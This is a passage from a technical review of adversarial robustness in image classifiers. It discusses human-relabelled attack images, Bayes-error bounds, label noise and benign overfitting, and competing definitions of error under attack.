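A more direct approach is to train on the relabelled images. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) did this with a small MNIST network in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*. They used the program of Tramèr and colleagues to make 500 edited digits, asked ten people to label them, and used the most common answer for each as its true label. They tested the network on handmade images from the earlier study and on ordinary attacks at a budget of 0.3.

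| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attacks | Invariance-based images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then edited digits | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at the same time | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

When the network was trained on the edited digits after adversarial training, it lost much of its resistance to ordinary attacks. Mixing edited digits with adversarial examples throughout training worked better, although the network still scored below an undefended one on the invariance-based images. The best choice depends on the attacks the owner expects. If invariance-based images make up between 43% and 90% of the attacks, the mixed network makes the fewest errors of the networks tested. Below that range the adversarially trained network is better, and above it the undefended one is.

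When Rauter and colleagues used labels assigned by the program instead of by people, the standard network's accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%. Training was also unstable, and the final figures may understate what the method can achieve, since the mixed network scored 87% on ordinary attacks and 76% on the invariance-based images after 923 rounds. But the evidence comes from one easy dataset, one small network and 100 test images of each kind. Someone also has to label the edited images, which on a large dataset takes far more work than reusing the original labels.

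### CIFAR-10 at the usual budget

MNIST budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are much larger than the 8/255, or about 0.03, that researchers normally use for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 and one of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower curtain. Neither result shows whether perturbations of 8/255 can change what people see.

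Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined whether attacks within the usual budget change an image's true class. Their best network has 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, most of them synthetic. Its accuracy is 93.68% on unaltered test images and 73.71% under AutoAttack, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these 2,629 images and rated their confidence. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images.

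Only some invalid images have changed their true class. In 39% of them, or about 280, most of the people and the network chose the same wrong class. One picture of a horse, for instance, had come to look like a dog. The researchers call these images deceptive and the rest, which show no clear object, ambiguous. The network changed its label on the deceptive images just as people did, but the benchmark counted this as an error. These images are evidence that the test penalises legitimate label changes, and they don't show that the network is excessively invariant.

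The same problem may affect training. When the researchers applied their weaker training attack to the horse image, the result could pass for either a horse or a dog. Adversarial training would still train the network to classify it as a horse.

The estimate for human accuracy comes from extending this small study to the whole test set. On average, the three people gave the original label to about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would also have given the original label to all 7,371 images on which the network succeeded. The estimate is then

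$$\frac{7371 + 1675}{10000} \approx 90.46\%.$$

Nobody labelled the 7,371 images for this study, and the calculation assumes that people would label them all correctly. This assumption can only make the human figure too high. It also rules out excessive invariance, because if the attack had changed an image's true class without changing the network's prediction, that image would be among the 7,371 and would count as one that people label correctly.

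Some of the human errors had nothing to do with the attack. People also misclassified some of the unaltered versions of the 2,629 photographs, which are only 32 pixels wide and include 632 that the network misclassified without any attack. The researchers report that human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions. This implies that people misclassified roughly 300 of the unaltered photographs if the 25% means percentage points, or roughly 400 if it means a relative drop. These account for about a third or more of the 954 errors behind the 90.46%.

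The same paper arrives at a similar limit for networks by another route. The researchers trained many networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, and fitted the loss with the formula

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. For ideal synthetic images, the fit gives E = 0.48. A second fitted relation between loss and accuracy turns this into an accuracy of about 90%, so the formula predicts that even unlimited scaling would leave robust accuracy there.

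Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement between the two figures as a sign that invalid images cause the limit. The agreement is suggestive but less precise than it looks, because another formula they fitted gives E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into about 87%. The extrapolation is also very long, from a little over 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations in training for their best network to the roughly 10<sup>30</sup> they estimate a network would need to match people.

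Networks remain far below either limit. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% over about six years, according to *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, but progress has since been slow. RobustBench still ranks the 2024 network first, at 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. A modified version called MeanSparse scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduces this to 73.10%. Invalid images can't explain most of the remaining gap, because 1,902 of the 2,629 failures were on images that still passed as their original class. Ordinary failures therefore account for about 19 of the 26 missing percentage points.

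### Separated photographs

The distances between images seem at first to rule out small changes that alter the true class. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance from each training image and each test image to the nearest training image of a different class. They did this for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a version of ImageNet restricted to some of its classes. The table gives the smallest distance for each dataset and comparison.

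| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual budget ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Every distance between differently labelled images is more than twice the budget, so their neighbourhoods do not overlap. The researchers first removed a few SVHN and ImageNet images that were very noisy or that appeared twice with different labels.

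Yang and colleagues prove, with a nearest-class construction like Leino and colleagues', that if whole classes are this far apart, a classifier exists with 100% robust accuracy. They conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict, and blame current training methods, which produce classifiers that do much better on training images than on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the difficulty to learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

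This is compatible with the studies in which people changed their labels. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between collected images, not the true labels of the uncollected images in between. Suppose a dataset on the unit interval contains four inputs: 0.2 and 0.42, labeled 0, and 0.7 and 0.8, labeled 1. The nearest inputs with different labels are 0.28 apart, more than twice the budget of 0.1. A classifier that switches halfway between them, at 0.56, has 100% robust accuracy on this dataset. But an attacker can move 0.42 to 0.51, where the true label is 1, and the classifier will still return 0. The perfect classifier gets 0.51 right, but its robust accuracy is 75% because it correctly changes its label between 0.42 and 0.51.

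Both findings hold on MNIST. The smallest distance between digits of different classes is 0.737, more than twice 0.3, so their neighbourhoods at a budget of 0.3 don't overlap. Yet people labelled 21 of 100 digits differently after the program of Tramèr and colleagues had edited them within that budget. The ℓ∞ distance helps explain this because it measures only the largest difference in any one pixel. Two different digits with nearly black and white pixels will almost always differ strongly somewhere, but an attacker can still change every pixel moderately, which can be enough to draw a different digit.

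Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements concern collected data and don't establish perfect robustness for the underlying distribution. Their claim that a classifier can have both high accuracy and high robust accuracy on these datasets still holds, because both scores use the labels of the original images. But the separation doesn't establish that such a classifier would be right about the perturbed images. That also requires the true label to stay constant throughout each neighbourhood, which Mangal and colleagues had to assume for their certificates.

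### Whether a smaller budget is enough

If neighbourhoods are too large, the natural solution is to shrink them. In the running example, the share of inputs with two true labels nearby shrinks in proportion to the budget. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found invalid versions of about 7% of the test images at a budget of 8/255, and a smaller budget would presumably give fewer. This solution is good but incomplete. Tramèr and colleagues ask researchers to choose their budgets more carefully, and invariance is the correct behaviour within a budget that never changes the true class.

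The safe budget differs between inputs and between directions of change. Tramèr and colleagues take a photograph of a goldfinch and replace the bird with a pineapple. The altered picture is at an ℓ2 distance of 19 from the original, yet random noise of the same size is imperceptible. To be robust within a budget of 19 or more, a classifier must label the pineapple "goldfinch". A smaller budget avoids this, but no longer requires the classifier to ignore the noise. The problem is likely to arise wherever a photograph contains a small object, because covering the object changes few pixels.

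A better distance would place the noise closer than the pineapple to the original. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every input is closer to all inputs of its own class than to any input of another class. The absolute difference on the unit interval fails this test, because 0.45 is closer to 0.55, which is in the other class, than to 0.2, which is in its own. They prove that finding an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification problem. With an aligned distance and one example of each class, one could label every new input correctly by finding the nearest example. Conversely, with a perfect classifier, one could define an aligned distance as 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between all others. An imperfectly aligned distance could still improve on ℓ2, but nobody can expect to find a fully aligned one first and then use it to build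 the classifier.

Training at a small budget may also affect a classifier's behaviour beyond that budget. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks at a range of budgets and tested them on the images that people had relabelled. Larger training budgets led to more errors, and even networks robust only to changes below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. A network trained at 0.2 was correct only 6% of the time under ordinary attacks of size 0.3, so it had lost most of its robustness at that size but was still excessively invariant. These errors lie outside the training budget, so they don't show that the smaller requirement was wrong. They are a side effect of meeting it by adversarial training, at least on MNIST.

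Bartoldson and colleagues propose correcting the score by removing the invalid images from the test while keeping the budget at 8/255 for the rest. This raises their network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. But the 727 invalid images came from attacks on one network, and attacks on another would produce different images, which people would have to inspect again. The correction also removes only images on which the network failed. To find images on which the network wrongly kept its label, someone would have to inspect the 7,371 successes too. Other kinds of data also need a judge, for instance when changing a few links alters the true class of a node in a graph, or when adding "not" to a film review reverses its meaning.

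## Ambiguous inputs and wrong training labels

In the running example, every input has one correct label, even an input as close to the boundary as 0.499. A blurry photograph, however, might show a cat or a small dog, with too little detail to tell which, and a clear photograph of a cat may be labelled "dog" by mistake. Researchers often call both problems label noise, but they have different consequences for robustness. A classifier can reasonably change its answer within a small neighbourhood when the correct label is uncertain, but a change that results from learning a wrong label is a defect.

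Asking more people to label each picture helps distinguish wrong labels from ambiguous inputs. Almost everyone will call the clear picture a cat, which corrects the wrong label. People will keep disagreeing about the blurry one, and the proportion who choose each label is the best available description of the right answer. From here on, "label noise" means only wrong labels.

### How common each problem is

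The CIFAR-10H dataset contains many human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*). More than a third of the images have no single agreed label (Zhang and Sun, 2024, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*). Most of the disagreement is slight, however. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) computes an uncertainty score from the same data and finds it below 0.1 for over 80% of the images. A single dissenting label may also be a mistake, so the data mix some errors with real ambiguity.

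Disagreement among human labelers still contains useful information. When Peterson and colleagues trained networks on the full distribution of human labels for each image instead of a single label, the networks resisted adversarial attacks better.

Labeling mistakes are also common in the test sets that researchers use to compare classifiers. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag suspicious labels in ten datasets and showed each flagged example to five people. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. This gave error rates of 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10 and 5.83% for ImageNet, and an average of at least 3.3% across the ten datasets. The true rates may be higher, because people checked only the examples the program had flagged.

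Many of these "errors" are ambiguous. Northcutt and colleagues found 2,916 in ImageNet, but a majority of people preferred a different label for only 1,428 of them. Most people saw both the recorded label and the suggested one in 597 images and neither in 293, and there was no majority for the other 598. In CIFAR-10, 18 of the 54 errors had a clear correction. A classifier that labels a mislabeled image correctly is marked wrong, but 54 images out of 10,000 explain very little of the 26 percentage points by which the best CIFAR-10 networks fall short of 100% robust accuracy.

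### Bayes error and blurred labels

The Bayes error is the error rate of the Bayes-optimal classifier. If p(k | x) is the probability that input x has the label k, the Bayes error is

$$\beta = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[1 - \max_k p(k \mid x)\Big].$$

The earlier squiggle, which is a 1 with probability 70%, contributes 0.3 to this average. Robust accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, because each input's neighbourhood includes the input itself, which the classifier must also classify correctly.

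Zhang and Sun argue that robustness adds a further unavoidable error. Requiring one label across a neighbourhood amounts to giving each input's label to all the points around it. When this is done for every input, each point gets a mixture of the labels within ε of it. This is a convolution of the data distribution with the neighbourhood, similar to blurring a photograph.

In the running example, a quarter of the neighbourhood of 0.45 has the label 1, so after blurring, the input 0.45 has the label 1 with probability 25%. This probability rises linearly from 0 at 0.4 to 1 at 0.6. Between those points, the less probable label has an average probability of 25%, and 20% of the inputs lie there, so blurring raises the Bayes error from zero to 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, ignoring the ends of the interval. Zhang and Sun prove that blurring can never reduce the Bayes error.

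The 5% is the lowest possible error rate if each input moves to a random point in its neighbourhood and keeps its label. Robust accuracy is stricter, because a single wrong point in the neighbourhood counts as a failure. (Limits for the random version belong with probabilistic robustness, which comes later.) For the strict version, Zhang and Sun give the formula

$$\zeta = \int_{K} q(x)\,dx \;+\; \int_{\text{outside } K} \Big(1 - \max_k q(k \mid x)\Big)\, q(x)\,dx.$$

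Here q(x) is the density of inputs at x after blurring, and q(k | x) is the blurred probability of label k at x. K is the set of points for which the most probable label under the blurred distribution is not the same everywhere within ε of the point. The first term counts every input in K as a failure. The second term adds up, over the remaining inputs, the chance that an input's label is not the most probable one.

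In the running example, the most probable label switches at 0.5, so K runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the first term is 0.2. Outside K the labels are certain, so the second term is zero. The total is 20%, which agrees with the earlier finding that no classifier can exceed 80% robust accuracy.

Zhang and Sun present 1 − ζ as an upper bound on any classifier's certified accuracy, and compare it with the accuracy that certified training had achieved. Moons is a set of points in two interlocking crescents, Chan is a more irregular set of points in the plane, and FashionMNIST contains small greyscale images of clothes. The bounds for Chan and FashionMNIST are approximations calculated from the ranges the paper reports.

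| Dataset | Budget (ℓ∞) | Certified accuracy | Claimed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 0.15 | 84.24% | 85.72% |
| Chan | 0.15 | 32.35% | 34% to 39% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.1 | 73.78% | about 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 62.84% | 67.49% |

The CIFAR-10 figure is the best result from 2023, up from 53.89% in 2017. If the bound were right, certified training would have had less than five percentage points left to gain.

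The bound for Chan can't be right, though. Its two classes are equally common, so a classifier that always returns the same label has a certified accuracy of 50%, well above the supposed maximum. The formula is wrong because it counts every input near one particular boundary against certified accuracy, and another classifier may have a better boundary or none.

Blurring the inputs along with their labels causes another error. In the version of the running example with no inputs between 0.39 and 0.61, the perfect classifier has a robust accuracy of 100%. But blurring moves some inputs into the gap, where the formula counts them as failures. The formula therefore gives ζ ≈ 4% and a supposed upper bound of 96%.

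The CIFAR-10 figure also depends heavily on how Zhang and Sun estimated the distribution. Moons has an exact formula, but the distribution of photographs is unknown, so they used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around each known image and adds up the bumps. Yang and colleagues had found that CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are at least 0.21 apart, about 27 times the budget of 2/255. Without the bumps, blurring the images by that budget would create no overlap between classes, and ζ would be zero. The overlap behind the 67.49% must therefore come from the bumps, whose width is a modeling choice. In response to the separation argument, Zhang and Sun say that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so some uncertainty is inevitable. That is reasonable, but their separate estimates of the ordinary Bayes error for FashionMNIST and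 CIFAR-10 are only 3.1% to 5.2%.

Certified accuracy on Moons fell from 84.24% to less than 0.00001% under a stricter requirement that the classifier match the recorded label of every sampled input in the neighbourhood. Where labels are uncertain, a large enough sample of nearby inputs will eventually include one with the less probable label, and then no classifier can pass. A criterion that judges neighbours by their own labels must therefore use each neighbour's most probable label rather than its recorded one.

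### The cost of having a boundary

A more recent theorem relates uncertainty to robustness without blurring anything. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, consider classifiers with two labels and define three quantities. The ordinary excess risk, E<sub>0</sub>, is a classifier's error rate minus the Bayes error. The adversarial excess risk, E<sub>ε</sub>, is its error rate under the worst perturbations minus the same Bayes error. The boundary term, B<sub>ε</sub>, is the share of inputs at which the classifier is not locally robust. For every classifier and every distribution,

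$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(E_0 + B_\varepsilon) \;\le\; E_\varepsilon \;\le\; E_0 + B_\varepsilon.$$

The proof treats each input separately. If the classifier gives the whole neighbourhood one label, an attacker gains nothing, so the excess error is the same as without an attack. If the classifier gives both labels within the neighbourhood, the attacker can produce the wrong one whichever label the input turns out to have. The error is then 100%. The Bayes error for two labels is at most 50%, so the excess is between 50% and 100%.

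If the straight-line rise from 0.4 to 0.6 were real uncertainty rather than a result of blurring, the Bayes error would be 5%. The Bayes-optimal classifier would still switch at 0.5 and would fail to be locally robust on 20% of the inputs. An attacker would succeed on all of these, so the error under attack would be 20%. The excess over the Bayes error would be 15%, which is between the theorem's limits of 10% and 20%.

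Zhang and colleagues then ask how small the adversarial excess risk can get when a method learns from n examples in d dimensions. The answer depends on how smoothly the probability of label 1 varies and on how many inputs are close to a tie. Let β̄ be the average smoothness over all directions (a harmonic mean) and β₋ the smoothness in the roughest direction, where 1 allows a steady slope and lower values allow sharper changes. Let α describe the near-ties: the share of inputs whose probability is within t of one half is at most a constant times t<sup>α</sup>. Up to constant factors, the best method's excess risk on the hardest distribution is

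$$n^{-\frac{\bar\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\bar\beta+d}} + \psi(\varepsilon), \qquad \psi(\varepsilon) = \begin{cases} \varepsilon^{\frac{\beta_-(1+\alpha)}{\beta_-+1}} & \text{if } \alpha\beta_- < 1, \\ \varepsilon & \text{if } \alpha\beta_- > 1, \end{cases}$$

with an extra logarithm in some cases where αβ₋ = 1. The first term shrinks as the data grow. The second does not, and on the hardest distributions it remains even for someone who knows the distribution exactly.

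The second term comes from places where the probability crosses one half and soon crosses back. A classifier can ignore this narrow strip and make ordinary errors inside it, or it can change its prediction there and give attackers two more boundaries to exploit. With β₋ = 1 and α = ½, this term is proportional to ε<sup>3/4</sup>, so a perturbation budget ten times smaller reduces it by a factor of only about 5.6.

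This choice also creates a conflict between accuracy and robustness. In one dimension, with the same smoothness and a budget of n<sup>−1/2</sup>, the best achievable adversarial excess risk is of order n<sup>−3/8</sup>. Methods that also have the best possible rate for ordinary accuracy can only reach n<sup>−1/3</sup>. Ignoring constants, the difference is a factor of n<sup>1/24</sup>, or about 1.8 for a million examples, so the conflict is mild in this case. The rates also assume that inputs fill the space without gaps, so they are of little use for photographs if the classes are as well separated as Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest.

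### What happens when a classifier learns a mistake

Large networks can fit their training data perfectly, including wrong labels, and still do well on test data. Researchers call this benign overfitting, but it does much more harm to accuracy when an attacker perturbs the inputs.

Suppose one training point at 0.23 has the label 1 by mistake. A classifier that fits this point has to return 1 there, even if it returns 0 everywhere else below 0.5. An attacker can move any input between 0.13 and 0.33 to 0.23 and get the wrong answer. The mistake barely lowers ordinary accuracy, since inputs rarely land on exactly 0.23, but it makes 20% of all inputs vulnerable.

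With 100 training points spread at random over the interval, each flipped with probability 5%, the damage is far greater. Take an input away from the ends and from the true boundary, such as 0.25. Each training point has a 20% chance of lying in its neighbourhood and a 5% chance of being flipped, so the chance of both is 1%. The probability that at least one flipped point lies within reach is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

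Collecting more data of the same quality makes matters worse. With 500 training points, the probability is over 99%.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, proved a general version of this argument for data concentrated in a limited number of small balls, each containing a single class. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed those conditions. Let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all inputs, and η the share of flipped labels. If the number of training points m satisfies

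$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\eta} \log \frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the training data has an error rate of at least 25% under attack. In the running example, N is 10, and the theorem needs about 9,600 points for 95% confidence. The direct calculation gives a worse result with only 100 points, so the theorem is quite loose here.

This bound is far too loose to be useful for images. The number of balls grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and Paleka and Sanyal estimate that MNIST would need more than 10<sup>784</sup> training images at a perturbation budget of 0.2. They also prove that no general theorem can give a much tighter bound. In high dimensions, training points are so far apart that a classifier can confine each wrong label to a tiny region that hardly any input can reach.

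Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 noisy copies of two pictures, one of a 0 and one of a 1, flipped some of the labels and trained a network until it fitted them all. For a range of flip rates, the test error stayed close to zero while the error under adversarial attack rose sharply. Most of the adversarial examples clustered around mislabelled training points of the opposite class. Adversarial examples were far fewer early in training, when the network had fitted the correct labels but not yet the wrong ones.

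Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks spread each mistake over a wide region because they favour smooth functions away from the data. They conjecture that for simple networks the damage occurs with far fewer examples than their theorem requires. The 2024 paper *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* also finds that fitting noise can make the risk under attack very large, even when the true function is robust.

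Human labeling mistakes reduce robustness less than random label flips do. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks on CIFAR-10 labels chosen by majority vote among three people. About 9% of these labels were wrong, yet the networks were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels. Networks trained with the same rate of random errors were clearly less robust. People mostly mislabel unusual images, which lie far from the rest, so an attacker starting from an ordinary image cannot easily reach them. The 63% in the example above is therefore pessimistic for real datasets. Correcting every label would still not make networks robust, as Sanyal and colleagues acknowledge.

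Adversarial training avoids some of these mistakes. After Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images, an ordinary network fitted every label. An adversarially trained one failed to fit 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. But at least 7,500 images had random labels, so the network still learned most of the errors. Adversarial training also has trouble distinguishing a mislabelled cat from a correctly labelled but unusual dog. When the network fails to fit the dog, it loses accuracy on similar dogs in the test set.

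### Mistakes that adversarial training creates

Adversarial training can also produce label noise when it copies an original label onto a perturbed input. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that the perturbed input's own label distribution may differ from the one it was assigned.

In the original running example, the training program may move 0.45 to 0.55 and keep the label 0, which is wrong. If the perturbations were random, 5% of the copied labels would be wrong, which equals the Bayes error after blurring. But an attack searches for points where the classifier's output differs from the copied label. Once the classifier is close to the truth, those points are mostly on the other side of the boundary, and up to 20% of the copied labels could be wrong. Uncertain labels cause a subtler version of this problem. If the probability of label 1 rises from 25% at 0.45 to 75% at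 0.55, an input moved from 0.45 to 0.55 will keep the label 0 three times out of four, when it should have that label only one time in four.

The paper uses this noise to explain robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images starts to fall while the network continues to improve on its training images. The network first learns the general pattern and later fits the errors in the labels, as it does with ordinary label noise. The paper proposes replacing the copied label with a corrected version of a network's predicted probabilities, and reports that this reduces the overfitting. The new labels depend on the quality of those predictions, so they may still differ from what people would call the perturbed image.

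### Which changes are legitimate

A classifier should be allowed to change its label when the most probable label changes. For example, if the probability of label 1 rises steadily as the input increases from 0.4 to 0.6, the classifier may change its label from 0 to 1 between inputs 0.45 and 0.55. A change between 0.2 and 0.23 caused by a mislabelled training point is still unacceptable, because label 0 is certain at both inputs.

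A change in prediction between 0.42 and 0.48 is harder to judge. The probability of label 1 rises from 10% to 40%, so 0 remains the better answer and a strict criterion would count the change as an error. But the answer 1 is still right 40% of the time at 0.48, and it would be odd to treat this change as harshly as the memorised mistake. Robust accuracy does not distinguish between these changes.

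The classifier's confidence can't show whether an input is ambiguous or a training label is wrong, because a network that has memorised a wrong label may be very confident about it. Telling the two apart requires human label probabilities for the perturbed input, and CIFAR-10H has them only for unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues' four raters judged attacked images, but four answers are too few to distinguish a 60–40 split in opinion from one rater's mistake.

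## Judging the prediction by the true label of the perturbed input

Robust accuracy compares the classifier's prediction at 0.55 with the true label at 0.45, so it counts a correct change of label between those two inputs as a failure. The obvious fix is to compare the prediction with the true label at 0.55.

### Three ways to count errors

Researchers have used several definitions of an error under attack. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort them by what they compare with F(x′), the classifier's prediction for the perturbed input. With O(x) again standing for the true label of x, each error is the share of inputs x for which some x′ within ε meets the condition:

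$$\begin{aligned}
\text{constant-in-the-ball error:}\quad & F(x') \ne O(x) \\
\text{prediction-change error:}\quad & F(x') \ne F(x) \\
\text{exact-in-the-ball error:}\quad & F(x') \ne O(x')
\end{aligned}$$

"Ball" is another word for the neighbourhood. The names with "ball" come from *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019); Diochnos and colleagues use the terms corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk. The usual benchmarks report the constant-in-the-ball error, which is 1 minus robust accuracy.

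For three classifiers in the running example, the errors are as follows.

| Classifier | Constant-in-the-ball | Prediction-change | Exact-in-the-ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rule (switches at 0.5) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Switches at 0.55 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |

The classifier that switches at 0.55 is wrong only between 0.5 and 0.55. An attacker can reach that interval from any input between 0.4 and 0.65, so the exact-in-the-ball error is 0.25. For the constant-in-the-ball error, the attacker succeeds on inputs from 0.45 to 0.5 by raising them to a point where the classifier outputs 1, and on inputs from 0.5 to 0.65 by choosing a point where it outputs 0. The two intervals have a total length of 0.2, which is the constant-in-the-ball error.

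Here the constant-in-the-ball error is 0.2 for every threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, so it gives no reason to prefer the true threshold, 0.5. The prediction-change error doesn't depend on the true label, and it is lowest for the classifier that always answers 1. Only the exact-in-the-ball error ranks the true rule first and the constant classifier last.

This criterion also turns small mistakes into large errors. A threshold t near 0.5 has an exact-in-the-ball error of 0.2 + |t − 0.5|, unless t is exactly 0.5, when the error is zero. A classifier that switches at 0.501 mislabels one input in a thousand, yet its error under attack is 0.201, because an attacker can move any input between 0.4 and 0.601 into the region it mislabels. The true rule no longer fails for a fifth of the inputs, but a classifier learned from examples will almost never find the threshold exactly, and nearly every approximation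 still fails for at least that many.

If the true label is constant throughout the neighbourhood of x, then O(x) = O(x′), and the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball conditions are the same. If the classifier is also right about x itself, all three conditions agree. The constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball errors therefore differ by at most the share of inputs with more than one true label in their neighbourhood. That share is 0.2 in the running example, and the differences in the table are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1.

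### When a constant answer beats the truth

When the budget exceeds 0.25, the constant-in-the-ball error is lower for a constant classifier than for the rule that generated the labels. That rule's error is twice the budget, for budgets up to 0.5, while the constant classifier's error stays at 0.5.

This happens at the smallest possible budget for some simple rules on strings of bits, where the distance is the number of bits that differ. Suppose the label is 1 only if the first three bits are all 1, the strings are random, and the attacker may flip one bit. In an eighth of the strings, the first three bits are all 1, and flipping any of them changes the label to 0. In another three eighths, exactly one of the three is 0, and flipping it changes the label to 1. The true rule's constant-in-the-ball error is therefore 50%. Always answering 0 has an error of only 12.5%, because it is wrong only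 when the original string's label is 1. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) proves that always answering 0 has a lower constant-in-the-ball error than every rule of this kind, however many bits the rule checks. The exact-in-the-ball error reverses the order, with 0% for the true rule and 50% for always answering 0.

The problem is worse for the parity rule, which returns 1 if the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true rule has a constant-in-the-ball error of 100%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50%.

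Diochnos and colleagues also describe a classifier that looks robust because it is wrong. Suppose the true label is 1 exactly when five particular bits are 1, but the classifier outputs 1 only when those five and 95 others are all 1. In a random string, about 50 of those 100 bits are 0, and an attacker must flip them all to change the output to 1, so the classifier withstands about 50 flips on average under the prediction-change definition. But setting the five relevant bits to 1 makes the true label 1, while the classifier almost certainly still outputs 0, so the average number of flips needed is at most six under the exact-in-the-ball definition. FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, produces such oversized rules for many targets.

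### What the exact criterion demands of a learner

A perfect score for the true rule is of limited use if no learner can get near it, and several theorems suggest that this is often the case. Diochnos and colleagues show that if a classifier is wrong on 1% of random n-bit strings, an attacker who changes about 1.17√n bits can raise its error to 50%, whatever the true rule. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 bits, or just over 1% of the string. This happens because, in high dimensions, even a small set of misclassified strings has a great many other strings close to it. They point out that the theorem doesn't carry over to photographs, which are not random bit strings.

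Gourdeau and colleagues prove a harsher result about learning from examples. Suppose the first two bits are equal in every string that occurs, and that one candidate rule copies the first bit while another copies the second. A learner can't tell the rules apart from any number of examples, because they agree on every string that occurs. But if an attacker flips one of these bits, the rules disagree on the resulting string, so any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. Its exact-in-the-ball errors under the two rules therefore add up to at least 100%, which means its error is at least 50% under one of them.

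The same argument shows that nearly every set of candidate rules is impossible to learn robustly when the learner knows nothing about how the inputs are distributed. The only exceptions are sets of at most two rules that disagree on every input. The constant-in-the-ball error avoids this problem because the learner gives each perturbed copy the label of its original. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* notes that learning guarantees exist for this error under any distribution, provided that some classifier can reduce it to zero.

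One version of the running example has no inputs between 0.39 and 0.61. If an attacker moves 0.39 to 0.47, whether the classifier answers correctly depends on the true label at 0.47, which nobody has observed. The exact criterion counts the answer as a possible error because that label is unknown. This seems right to me, though it is inconvenient.

Learning becomes possible, within limits, with some knowledge of the distribution. Gourdeau and colleagues consider rules that require certain bits to be 1, applied to strings that are random or similarly spread out. They show that a reasonable number of examples is enough if the attacker can change a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the string length, but not if the attacker's budget grows faster than that.

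### Letting the judge decide what counts as close

An earlier proposal changes the distance measure as well as the label. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, use an oracle, the process that generates the true labels. They suppose that the oracle extracts features from an input, compares inputs by those features and then assigns a label. An input x′ is an adversarial example for x only if the classifier labels the two differently, the oracle labels them the same, and the distance between them in the oracle's features is below a limit δ.

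Their criterion, strong-robustness, requires

$$P\big(F(x) = F(x') \;\big|\; O(x) = O(x'),\; d_O(x, x') < \delta\big) > 1 - \eta,$$

where d<sub>O</sub> is the oracle's distance and η is a small tolerance. Changing the background of a handwritten 0 can alter many pixels and still count as a tiny change, because a reader ignores the background.

If the oracle on the unit interval uses the ordinary distance, the true rule passes, since the criterion never compares 0.45 with 0.55. But a classifier that always answers 1 also passes, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, and they call such a model useless. Excluding changes of the true label from the test removes the unfair penalties, but the test then cannot detect a classifier that ignores such a change.

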